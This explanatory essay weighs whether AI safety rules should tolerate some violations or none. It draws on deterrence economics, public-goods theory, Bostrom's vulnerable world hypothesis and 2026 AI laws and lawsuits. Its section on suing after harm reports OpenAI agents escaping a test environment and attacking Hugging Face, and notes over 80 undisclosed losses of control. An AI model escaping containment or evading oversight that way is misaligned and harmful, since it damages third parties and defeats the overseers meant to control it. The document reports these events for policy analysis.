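# Tolerating some violations or none: how strict AI safety rules need to be

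## What tolerating a violation means, and when one is too many

AI safety rules are requirements that governments, treaties or companies impose on the people who build and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They range from a duty to tell users that a chatbot is a machine to proposed bans on training the most capable systems. Some people will break these rules, as some drivers speed and some taxpayers cheat. Enforcers can accept a small number of violations and deal with each one afterwards, or they can try to prevent them all. Preventing every violation usually takes more surveillance and blocks more harmless activity, so it needs a justification. That justification depends largely on how much harm a single violator can do and whether anyone can undo that harm.

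### Two rules, each broken by one in a hundred

The European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers since 2 August 2026 to make clear to people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless the context makes this obvious, according to the law firm Goodwin's briefing *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Breaking the Act's transparency rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Cooley's briefing *EU AI Act* (2026). Suppose one chatbot operator in a hundred omits the notice, and all operators have about the same number of users. One user in a hundred may then mistake a machine for a person, while the other 99 still get the notice. A regulator who discovers the omission months late can order the company to add the notice and fine it for the delay.

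The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research organisation, proposes a very different rule. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes that states halt dangerous advances in AI until development can go ahead without catastrophic risks, including human extinction. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. If the fears behind the agreement are right, and one developer in a hundred trains a forbidden system and loses control of it, nobody is protected by the fact that the other 99 obeyed.

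Compliance is 99% in both cases, so the rate of compliance cannot by itself tell a regulator whether a rule is working well enough.

The two rules also apply at different stages. Developing a system means building it, chiefly by training it on large amounts of data, and deploying it means putting it to use, for instance as a chatbot on a company's website. Training the largest systems takes a great deal of computing power, or compute, which engineers count in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). They often measure hardware stocks in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, which can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second in the number format common in training. A training run of 10^25 FLOP would occupy 10,000 such chips for about a month if they averaged 40% of that speed. Few organisations own that many chips, but thousands can deploy a chatbot.

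Open-weight models blur this division. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone can copy and run the model. A regulator can order a company to switch off a model running on the company's servers, but it has no comparable way to recall a published file. One developer who publishes a forbidden model therefore makes it available to everyone with the hardware to run it.

### Permission, tolerance and three kinds of zero

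The law lets a provider omit the chatbot notice when the context makes it unnecessary, so that omission is not a violation. A provider that owes the notice and leaves it out does break the rule, even if no regulator ever contacts it. Regulators tolerate violations of this kind when they knowingly leave some of them in place, either because they decline to punish them or because they choose not to pay to find them. A regime's residual violation is whatever remains undetected or unstopped while the regime works as designed.

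Regulators can measure that residual as a share of all actors or by the size of the largest violation, and the two measures can lead to opposite conclusions. If 99 developers have 1,000 H100-equivalents each and one has 100,000, a single violator is always 1% of developers. But if the violator is the large developer, about half of all the compute is in breach. The share is informative when violators are similar and each does limited damage. When one large project could be disastrous, regulators need a limit on the size of any violation that might escape them.

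"Zero tolerance" is equally ambiguous. In everyday use it often means that the authorities punish every offence, however minor. For catastrophic risks it has to mean a stricter regime, designed to prevent or stop every violation of a given kind. A regime could also aim to make the violation physically impossible, for instance by ensuring that nobody has the necessary equipment.

Even certain punishment cannot guarantee zero violations. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a small number of people, whom he calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. If a technology is destructive enough, deterrence fails against them even when every perpetrator is certain to be caught. Making the act physically impossible would stop them, but whether that can be done depends on the technology. An atomic bomb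 requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. If a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough, no government could have removed the ingredients from circulation. Authorities can also intercept attempts by watching closely enough to stop them during preparation. Interception can bring violations to zero while leaving them physically possible, provided that preparation takes long enough and looks different from innocent work.

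### How harm grows with the number of violators

Whether a rule can tolerate some violations or none depends on how harm rises as more actors break it. The table shows the harm as a share of the worst possible outcome, for a rule that binds 100 similar actors.

| How harm grows | 1 violator | 10 violators | 50 violators | 100 violators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 1% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
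| Only past a threshold (here 50) | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| In full from the first violation | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Where harm is proportional to the number of violations, preventing any one of them does the same amount of good, and regulators can stop when the harm avoided no longer justifies the effort. The chatbot notice is roughly this kind of case. Where there is a threshold, regulators can leave many violators alone, as long as they know where the threshold lies and how close the number of violations is to it. Where the first violation does all the harm, cutting the number of violators from ten to one doesn't reduce the harm.

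Economists reached a similar classification by studying public goods, which are benefits that nobody can be kept from enjoying and that one person's enjoyment does not use up. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) explains why markets may supply too little AI safety. Everyone benefits from a precaution, but the company that takes it bears the cost, so each company is tempted to free-ride by enjoying the precautions of others and skipping its own.

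How damaging free-riding is depends on how individual contributions combine. The standard assumption is that they add up. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985) analyses two other possibilities. For a weakest-link good, the smallest contribution sets the level for everybody, so X = min xᵢ, where xᵢ is person i's contribution and X is the amount the whole community gets. The usual illustration is a round island whose residents each build a stretch of sea wall. The water comes in at the lowest stretch, so extra height elsewhere is wasted. For a best-shot good, the largest contribution sets the level, so X = max xᵢ.

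If obeying a rule counts as contributing to a shared good, the contributions add up when harm grows in proportion to violations, and the good depends on its weakest link when the first violation causes the full harm. Restraint in training dangerous systems is a weakest-link good if the danger depends on the most capable system that anyone builds. Remedies are often best-shot goods, because one laboratory that finds a fix can give it to everyone. A violation that would otherwise be intolerable may become tolerable if such a fix exists and spreads quickly enough.

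The economist Scott Barrett applied these distinctions to global problems in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Cuts in greenhouse gases add up, no matter where they are made. Polio vaccines were a best-shot good: researchers in the United States developed them and the whole world used them. Defence against bioterrorism is a weakest-link good, because a pathogen released in one country threatens every other. Protection against drug resistance is another, because careless prescribing in any one country can breed resistant strains that travellers carry abroad. Barrett expects governments to respond to a weak link elsewhere by spending less on preventing an attack and more on limiting its damage, for instance by stockpiling vaccines. That response is reasonable for a disease with a vaccine but offers little protection against a harm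 that nobody knows how to limit.

One advantage of weakest-link goods is that people have a strong reason to contribute when they know that nobody else can make up for a missing contribution. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the theory with groups of people who decided one after another how much to contribute. As the theory predicts, free-riding was lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under the best-shot rule. But the incentive works only on people who want the good and agree that their own breach would ruin it, so it does not work on a developer who believes that a forbidden system is safe.

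Bostrom's paper takes the argument to its extreme. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that at some level of technology, the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, no reliable mechanism solves problems between states, and people's motives vary widely. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in global output of more than half, lasting over a decade.

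Several of the vulnerabilities Bostrom describes match rows of the table. In "easy nukes", anyone can build a bomb from household materials. If more than one person in a million would use it, as he thinks plausible, a world of eight billion contains over 8,000 such people. "Worse global warming" is a threshold case, in which no single actor matters but many small harms add up to disaster. Bostrom imagines an action that devastates civilisation once half the population takes it, and he suspects that saving each person under 1% of their yearly income would be enough to tempt that half. In a third kind of case, a few powerful states could each cause the devastation alone and have reasons to, such as fear that a rival will strike first.

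Bostrom also estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from technologies like easy nukes by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows in advance whether a new technology would need one, a thousand or a million destructive people to cause a catastrophe. Halving a number lowers it by about 0.3 of a power of ten. If the unknown number could lie anywhere across three to six powers of ten, halving the residual changes the outcome in only 5% to 10% of cases.

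He treats the hypothesis as an open question, and the economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts its premise. Hanson has yet to see a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage with guns, germs, computer hacking or other usual means, and he adds that extreme cases make bad law. His objections are a good reason to demand evidence before placing a rule in the bottom row of the table, where most AI rules do not belong. They are a weaker reason to treat a rule as proportional once there is evidence that a single breach could be catastrophic. Very few violators could start any of the three catastrophic risks from advanced AI that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2025) names in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*: destructive chaos from weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and the loss of control to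 rogue AI systems.

### The chance of at least one violation

For rules of this kind the quantity to watch is the probability that anyone at all breaks them. Suppose that each of N actors has a probability p of violating the rule in a given year, and that they decide independently. Each one complies with probability 1 − p, so all of them comply with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one violation is therefore

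P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p at 1%, the chance of at least one violation each year is 4.9% for five actors, 18% for twenty, and 63% for a hundred. To bring the figure for a hundred actors down to 1%, each actor's yearly probability of violation would have to fall to about 0.01%. Limiting how many actors can violate the rule can be easier than making each one that reliable. Bostrom suggests doing this in biology by having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that laboratories don't need their own DNA synthesis machines.

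A probability of 1% may also be too low an estimate, even for people who mean well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group whose members each want to take a step only if it would benefit everyone. Nobody knows the step's true value V. Each member sees V plus a random error and goes ahead if the result is positive, so a member whose error is large enough will act even when V is negative. If F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x, each member acts with probability p = 1 − F(−V), and the chance that at least one of N members acts is 1 − F(−V)^N. If V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, a single member acts wrongly 16% of the time. The chance that somebody does is about 50% with four members and 97% with twenty. The most optimistic member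 effectively decides for the group, which is known as the unilateralist's curse.

Their clearest historical case is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so but had not. He thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should hold back more than their own judgement suggests, for example by deferring to a majority vote or to existing law. They concede that much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries, which counts against their proposal. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among officials with access to them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, builds on that concession. Bostrom and colleagues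 answer that successful mavericks may simply be more memorable than failed ones, and that earlier societies suppressed independent action so heavily that some extra recklessness helped. The historical record also cannot include a maverick whose mistake ended civilisation, because nobody would be left to write it down. History is therefore a fair guide to leaks and inventions with limited downsides, but a poor guide to acts whose harm has no such limit.

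Both formulas assume that actors decide independently, but in practice they often do not. Competitors watch one another, read the same research and respond to the same rumours. In the extreme case, where all hundred actors make the same choice, the chance of at least one violation falls from 63% to 1%, but any violation then involves all of them. For an intermediate case, suppose that a rumour that a rival is cheating spreads in one year out of twenty. In such a year each actor violates the rule with probability 20%, and in other years nobody does. Each actor's average is still 1% a year, and the chance of at least one violation drops to about 5%. However, the chance of ten or more violators in the same year rises from less than one in ten million to about 5%. Shared motives therefore lower the risk if the first violation does all the harm, but raise it sharply if harm starts at ten violations.

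If cheating is more rewarding when others comply, one actor may also violate the rule because the rest follow it. In the extreme case, each of the hundred actors still has a 1% chance of violating the rule in a given year, but no two do so in the same year, so exactly one violation occurs every year.

### When zero is out of reach

Critics of strict regimes can fairly object that no enforcement body can guarantee zero violations. Inspectors miss things, and any violation probability p above zero eventually produces a violation. The practical aim is then to keep h, the probability of a catastrophic violation in a given year, low. If h stays constant, the chance of getting through T years without a catastrophic violation is (1 − h)^T.

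At a yearly risk of 10%, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for ten years is 35%. At 1% the chance is 90%, and at 0.1% it is 99%. Over a century, a yearly risk of 1% leaves only a 37% chance. The same formula gives the time it takes for the chance of avoiding catastrophe to fall to a chosen level. It falls to 90% after about ten years at a yearly risk of 1%, and after about a hundred years at 0.1%. If every violation were catastrophic, it would fall to 90% after about two years with the five actors of the earlier example, whose combined yearly risk is 4.9%, and after five or six weeks with the hundred actors, whose combined risk is 63%.

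Bostrom points out that a vulnerability can close when somebody develops a protection against it, so delaying a dangerous technology helps even if its arrival is certain, provided people use the time to develop that protection. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose is likewise meant to last until AI development can proceed safely. A yearly risk of failure that can be acceptable for a ten-year halt would be too high for a permanent ban, because even a small constant risk eventually adds up to near-certain failure. For a permanent ban to last, the yearly risk would have to keep falling.

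The yearly risk also depends on what happens after a violation begins. Reactive suppression means finding and stopping violations once they have started. Let q be the probability that a violation escapes it for long enough to cause the catastrophe. With independent actors the yearly risk is then

h = 1 − (1 − pq)^N.

With a hundred actors and p at 1%, the yearly risk is 63%. Stopping nine in ten violations before they do damage cuts it to about 10%, and stopping 99 in a hundred cuts it to 1%. Inspection and rapid shutdown lower q, and restrictions on who can obtain the necessary compute lower N. Penalties, which most legal systems try first, lower p.

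## When penalties after the fact are enough

Governments enforce most laws by punishing some of the people who break them, rather than by making violations impossible. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker published a model of crime that explains when this is enough to keep violations low, and why a government that takes its costs into account will usually tolerate some.

### When breaking a rule doesn't pay

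Becker assumed that people break a rule when they expect to come out ahead. Let g be what the violator gains, s the penalty, and c the chance that the authorities detect the violation and impose the penalty. The expected penalty is c × s, so the threat deters the violation when

c × s > g.

Suppose a company would save $1 million by skipping a safety test. A one-in-ten chance of a $20 million fine would cost it $2 million on average, so it runs the test. If the fine is $5 million, the average cost is $500,000, so the company skips the test and treats the occasional fine as a business expense.

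Raising c takes more inspectors, and each additional inspector tends to prevent less harm than the one before. Suppose that without inspections companies would break a rule 100 times a year, that each violation costs the public $1 million, and that each inspection team costs $5 million a year and halves the remaining violations. The first team prevents 50 violations, the second 25, the third about 12 and the fourth about 6. A fifth would prevent about 3, so the government would spend $5 million to avoid $3 million of harm. It does better to stop at four teams and accept about 6 violations a year.

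By the same arithmetic, near-total prevention is worthwhile when each violation does enough harm. At $1 billion per violation, even the fourteenth team would pay for itself, and violations would fall to about one every 160 years. Under Becker's model, tolerating violations therefore makes sense only where one more violation costs less than preventing it.

The expected penalty is the chance of punishment multiplied by the size of the fine, so a government can save money by halving the chance and doubling the fine. At the limit, it would employ very few inspectors and impose the heaviest available penalty for every offence. Bond and Hagerty (2009), in *Preventing crime waves*, call this argument simple and compelling but troubling, because almost all real laws set different penalties for different offences.

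### Certainty deters more than severity

Research on crime suggests that a small chance of a large penalty deters people less than a large chance of a small one, so bigger fines may not make up for having fewer inspectors. In *Perceptual Deterrence* (2024), a review that draws on work by the criminologist Daniel Nagin and others, the social psychologist Tom Tyler ranks the likelihood of punishment as most important, then its speed, then its severity. Decades of research have produced no evidence that the death penalty deters crime. Tyler also cites an estimate that a chance of punishment below about 30% changes behaviour little, so very small risks may have no effect at all.

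Deterrence depends on the risk that people perceive. In one study from 1982, drunk driving fell after the authorities publicised a crackdown, then returned to its old level once drivers realised that the police still caught few of them. Announcing a new enforcement office can have the same short-lived effect if it brings no cases.

Tyler also doubts that perceived risk explains much behaviour. In a 1993 study of drug laws, it accounted for only about 5% of the variation in drug use. He argues that officials expect too much of deterrence and, when penalties work less well than they hoped, impose harsher ones that reduce the public's trust in them. He thinks people obey mainly because they see an authority as legitimate, which depends on whether it listens to them, explains its decisions and applies its rules evenly. Much of the evidence comes from his own research, although he reports that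 others have widely replicated the finding.

The 5% figure is weaker evidence against penalties than it looks. If nearly everyone thinks robbing a bank leads to prison, differences in perceived risk will explain little about who robs banks, but abolishing the punishment could still lead to many more robberies. The study also concerns individual drug users, whereas the developers of the most capable AI systems are companies whose lawyers read statutes and estimate liabilities. Tyler notes that deterrence works better for economically motivated crimes than for those committed in the heat of the moment.

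His review is more directly useful on where to put inspectors. Police can't watch everyone, so he recommends concentrating on the people and places with the highest risk, where a realistic number of officers can raise the chance of punishment enough for people to notice. An AI regulator could plausibly examine each of a dozen large developers every year, but not thousands of companies that run chatbots. For those companies, it would depend on users to complain and employees to report their own company, and people are more willing to help an authority they consider fair.

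Penalties can also weaken people's existing motives for following rules. Tyler cites *A Fine Is a Price*, a 2000 paper by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, who found that more parents collected their children late after Israeli day-care centres began fining them for it. The modest fine had turned an obligation into a service that parents could buy. Similarly, a small penalty for skipping a safety report could lead a developer that had been writing the reports out of a sense of duty to pay the penalty instead.

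### Why small and large violations need different penalties

Heavy penalties for every offence create a further problem, which the economist George Stigler described in 1970. If armed robbery carries the same sentence as murder, the threat of punishment gives a robber no reason to spare a witness. Marginal deterrence addresses this by making the penalty rise with each step up in seriousness.

Suppose the largest fine available is $200 million, the chance of punishment is 25%, and the law imposes the full fine for any violation. The expected penalty is then $50 million whatever the violation. A developer that would gain $60 million by omitting a required test and $90 million by training a forbidden model would net an expected $10 million from the first and $40 million from the second, so it trains the model. If the law cuts the fine for omitting the test to $40 million, the expected penalty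 for that violation drops to $10 million. The developer then omits the test instead, because doing so nets an expected $50 million, compared with $40 million for training the model.

Bond and Hagerty point out, however, that leniency towards small violations tempts some people who would otherwise have complied. A second developer might gain $30 million from omitting the test and $45 million from the forbidden model. The uniform fine deterred it from both, but under the graded fines it can make a net $20 million by omitting the test.

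Bond and Hagerty discuss earlier economists who suggested keeping the maximum fine for every violation and watching more closely for serious ones. In the example, a 50% chance of punishment for the forbidden model would make its expected penalty $100 million, which is more than either developer could gain from it. The second developer would still run its tests. But once an agency has hired its staff, it saves nothing by watching small violations less, and the same staff can give each violation less attention when there are more of them. Bond and Hagerty conclude that graded penalties are most valuable when crime is already high.

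### What AI laws threaten in December 2026

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products. Providers had a year to adapt before enforcement began. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission can evaluate these models, restrict access to the market, and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. It does not appear to have fined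 a model provider yet. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. As enacted, it allows a fine of up to $1 million per violation. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI may have broken the law by releasing new models without the risk assessments it had promised to publish.

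New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has no enforcement record yet. It covers developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report safety incidents, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). On 17 November, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce it, as EconoTimes reported in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*.

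Becker's condition shows how differently these penalties work. Suppose a developer expects to gain $500 million by releasing a model several months before finishing the safety work the law requires. The chance of punishment needed to deter it is the gain, g, divided by the penalty, s.

| Penalty | Amount | Chance of punishment needed |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, or a first violation of the RAISE Act | $1 million | Even certainty is too little |
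| Later violation of the RAISE Act | $3 million | Even certainty is too little |
| AI Act, developer with $50 billion in revenue | $1.5 billion | Above 33% |
| AI Act, developer with $10 billion in revenue | $300 million | Even certainty is too little |

A company would have to be fined $1 million for each of more than 500 violations before the fines outweighed the gain. A fine that size may still be adequate for a late report, which saves a developer little, and publicity can hurt a company more than the fine itself. But neither state's fines can deter a company that has hundreds of millions of dollars at stake.

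The European fine is large enough to deter the biggest companies if the Commission would impose something close to the maximum at least one time in three. For companies with less than about $16.7 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is less than $500 million, so the fine is weakest against a young company with modest sales that hopes to overtake the leaders. Exclusion from the European market may be the stronger threat. A company that earned a quarter of its $50 billion revenue in Europe would lose $500 million in revenue within about two weeks if it were excluded.

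The AI Act also leaves marginal deterrence largely to the Commission's judgement, because the maximum fine for a missing chatbot notice is the same as for failing to control the risks of the most capable models. That maximum is $1.5 billion, which leaves plenty of room to fine the failure to control risks more heavily. New York's maximum rises with the number of earlier violations, so it gives a developer no reason to keep its first breach small.

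California took a step towards certainty in September, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two AI auditing laws. The laws create a registry of AI auditors and set criteria for independent organisations that verify AI systems, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The state has until 2029 to set up the registry.

### Suing after the harm

Reactive enforcement can take years even when a product is in public use. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Florida sued three and a half years later, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) presents the case as the first of its kind by a state. Florida alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam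 Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, damages, an injunction and the surrender of profits, and has named OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant.

Boone reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) that at least eight states had sued over ChatGPT by mid-November. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into the chatbot and would keep improving them.

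If the allegations are true, the harm built up user by user during those years. Although an earlier order would have spared some people, a late one can still spare others, so reactive enforcement has some value here despite its slowness. But the states allege that ChatGPT coached people to kill themselves or others, and damages can't reverse any deaths that resulted.

California moved faster after OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July. The state announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November, a little under four months after the disclosure. The attack itself had lasted about two and a half days.

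The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance rather than on SB 53. SB 53 did not cover the attack, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The complaint alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, missed signs of their escape, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI's spokesperson answered that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. The case has not yet been decided.

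The complaint also suggests how much a regulator can miss. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. A regulator that relied on public disclosures would have known of at most a third of the incidents, and could have punished only any of those that were violations.

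California wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, along with restitution, court orders and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations. At that rate it would take 100,000 violations by both defendants to reach $500 million, so the way a court counts violations matters more than the sum attached to each. Surrendering profits is potentially far more expensive, but it can't deter on its own. A violator who keeps the gain when undetected and merely returns it when caught still comes out ahead on average. If the violator must return g and also pay a fine s, the threat deters when

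c × (g + s) > g, or s > g × (1 − c)/c.

If a violator gains $500 million and has a one-in-three chance of being punished, the fine has to exceed $1 billion, on top of forfeiting the gain, to deter the violation. If the chance of punishment is 90%, an additional fine of about $56 million is enough.

Nobody at OpenAI is accused of choosing to attack Hugging Face, so the threat of a penalty could have prevented the incident only by making the company spend more on precautions. Suppose better containment costs $50 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of an escape from 10% to 1%. A company that considers only its own costs will buy it only if it expects an escape to cost more than about $556 million in penalties and other losses.

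Officials have since begun to change the rules. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had earlier opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). Such reforms depend on society surviving the first incident well enough to learn from it.

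### Making it cheaper to comply

A government can also deter violations by lowering the cost of compliance. This reduces g, because avoiding that cost is part of what a violator gains. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) argues that AI will lower the cost by taking over much of the work that rules require. AI systems could test other AI systems, write reports on the results, watch for security incidents and notify regulators.

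Automating compliance could save firms a substantial amount. O'Keefe and Frazier cite estimates that the average firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on regulatory tasks, and that California's consumer privacy law initially cost businesses about $55 billion to comply with. If a company saves $20 million by ignoring a rule and has a 10% chance of punishment, only a fine above $200 million will deter it. If automation cuts the cost of compliance to $2 million, the fine only has to exceed $20 million. Cheaper compliance also weakens the complaint that strict rules favour large firms, which can afford legal departments that start-ups can't.

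O'Keefe and Frazier, who usually disagree about how much to regulate AI, propose "automatability triggers". A legislature would pass a rule now, but it would take effect only once AI can automate compliance at an acceptable cost. This suits rules that mainly require testing and paperwork. It is risky for rules meant to prevent catastrophe, because the dangerous capability might arrive before the tools that make compliance affordable. They recognise the danger of regulating too late as well as too early.

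Automation also leaves some costs in place, as they acknowledge. An AI system can write a safety report in minutes, but a developer whose model is found to be unsafe still has to delay or redesign it. In the earlier example, the $500 million came from reaching the market months ahead, and cheaper paperwork would barely reduce that gain. A ban on training certain models costs a developer whatever it could have earned from them, however little it spends proving compliance. Automated compliance therefore strengthens the case for strict reporting and testing rules much more than the case for strict prohibitions. Better automated checks could also reduce wrongful penalties, which are a drawback of any strict rule.

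### Where penalties stop working

Becker's condition assumes that the violator can pay. A start-up with $100 million in assets can lose no more than that, so raising its possible fine from $100 million to $1.5 billion does not deter it further. Its investors can lose their stake, but they may have accepted that risk from the start for a chance at an enormous gain. Requiring insurance or a deposit before training begins would help, and holding executives personally liable might too, as long as the possible damage is no larger than an insurer could cover.

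Some violators are out of reach of penalties. The AI Act applies to companies outside the EU if they supply the European market, as 高 (2026) notes in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. This gives the Commission power over any company that wants European customers, but very little over a laboratory that a foreign government protects, or over anonymous developers who modify an open-weight model and publish the result.

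Delay weakens the threat too. If a company values money a year from now at 20% less than money today, in the sense that it would need $1.20 next year to give up $1 now, a fine that arrives four years after the violation feels less than half as heavy. The 33% chance of punishment in the AI Act example would have to rise to 69%. A developer may also expect its success to put it beyond punishment, because by the time of the judgment its system will have made it too rich, too powerful or too important to its government. If w is the probability of that, the condition becomes

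c × (1 − w) × s > g.

When w is one half, the chance of punishment needed to deter the developer doubles from 33% to 67%, even with no delay. If the developer is sure it will win first, no fine deters it. Tyler's review adds that cost-benefit calculations do not usually drive people to terrorism, which fits Bostrom's view that punishment cannot deter the apocalyptic residual.

Penalties that deter most violations may not be enough when the harm can't be repaired. Suppose that twenty developers each have a 5% chance of committing a catastrophic violation in a given year, and that the threat of punishment cuts this to 1%. By the standards of criminology, that would be an extraordinary success. But if the developers decide independently, the yearly chance of at least one violation falls from 64% to 18%, which is still far too high. California's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees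 who see a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". If they are right, the state would have to stop such a violation while it was under way, because no later judgment could repair the harm.

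## How violations spread when enforcement is overloaded

Becker's model treats the chance of punishment as something the government sets, but that chance also depends on how many people are breaking the rule. A regulator with enough staff for ten cases a year can pursue every violator if ten companies cheat, but only one in ten if a hundred do. Each violator beyond the tenth lowers the others' chance of punishment, which tempts more companies to cheat.

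The public policy scholar Mark Kleiman called this enforcement swamping. He and Beau Kilmer worked out its consequences in a 2009 paper, "The Dynamics of Deterrence", which Kleiman summarised in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009). Kleiman illustrated the idea with a classroom. When one child in a well-behaved class throws a spitball, the teacher can respond at once, and the others learn that they wouldn't get away with it either. In an unruly class, she is too busy breaking up a fight to notice. The same children with the same teacher can end up orderly or unruly, depending on chance events early in the lesson.

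### One rule, two stable outcomes

In *When Brute Force Fails*, a report to the US Department of Justice, Kleiman (2005) imagined 1,000 commuters who can each pay $10 to park legally or risk a $30 ticket. The only attendant can write 100 tickets a day. The same reasoning applies to AI developers. Suppose that 100 developers would each save $1 million a year by ignoring a testing rule, and that the regulator can fine at most 10 violators a year, at $3 million each. If the regulator chooses whom to fine at random, each violator's risk depends on how many others are violating the rule.

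| Violators | Chance of a fine | Expected fine | Does violating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | 100% | $3 million | No |
| 20 | 50% | $1.5 million | No |
| 30 | 33% | $1 million | Break-even |
| 50 | 20% | $600,000 | Yes |
| 100 | 10% | $300,000 | Yes |

With fewer than 30 violators, the expected fine exceeds the saving. Some violators start to comply, which raises the risk for the rest, and violations die out. With more than 30, the expected fine is smaller than the saving, so more developers cheat and the risk keeps falling until all 100 are in breach. Thirty is the tipping point. If K is the number of violators the regulator can punish, s the penalty and g the gain from violating, the tipping point is

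V* = K × s/g.

Full compliance and full violation are both stable, because in either case no developer would gain by changing its behaviour alone. A regulator that sees every developer breaking a rule therefore can't conclude that the penalty is too small or that the developers are unusually dishonest. The same penalty might keep violations near zero if the industry had started out compliant.

Full violation also leads to more punishment. The regulator imposes ten fines a year without reducing violations, while under full compliance it imposes none. If it only raised the penalty, it would need fines of more than $10 million to end full violation. It could instead hire enough staff for 34 cases a year, which would bring the expected fine just above $1 million even with all 100 in breach. Once violations had collapsed, it could reassign the extra staff, because ten cases a year are enough to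 keep compliance high.

But cutting enforcement after such a success makes the system more fragile. When the staff can handle ten cases, compliance recovers from any shock that produces fewer than 30 violators, but when they can handle only five, that threshold falls to 15. The rumour imagined earlier, which led each of 100 actors to cheat with probability 20%, would produce about 20 violators. The larger staff would restore compliance, but under the smaller one violations would rise to 100. Kleiman acknowledged that commuters could overwhelm his attendant if they all agreed to park illegally on the same day, but thought such coordination unlikely without a meeting or a conspiracy. Coordination may be more likely among AI developers, who can all react within days to a rival's release.

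### Concentrating on a few violators at a time

Kleiman and Kilmer's most useful result is that a regulator doesn't need extra staff to end a situation in which everyone violates. Kleiman explained it with a game between two people, Al and Bob. Complying costs each of them $10, the penalty for violating is $15, and the authorities can punish only one violation per round. If both violate, each faces an expected penalty of $7.50, which is less than the cost of complying, so both violate.

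Now the authorities announce that if both violate, they will punish Al. Al is certain to face the $15 penalty if he violates, so he complies. That leaves Bob as the only possible violator, so he would certainly be punished too, and he also complies. The authorities have changed only whom they would punish first, and they don't have to punish anyone.

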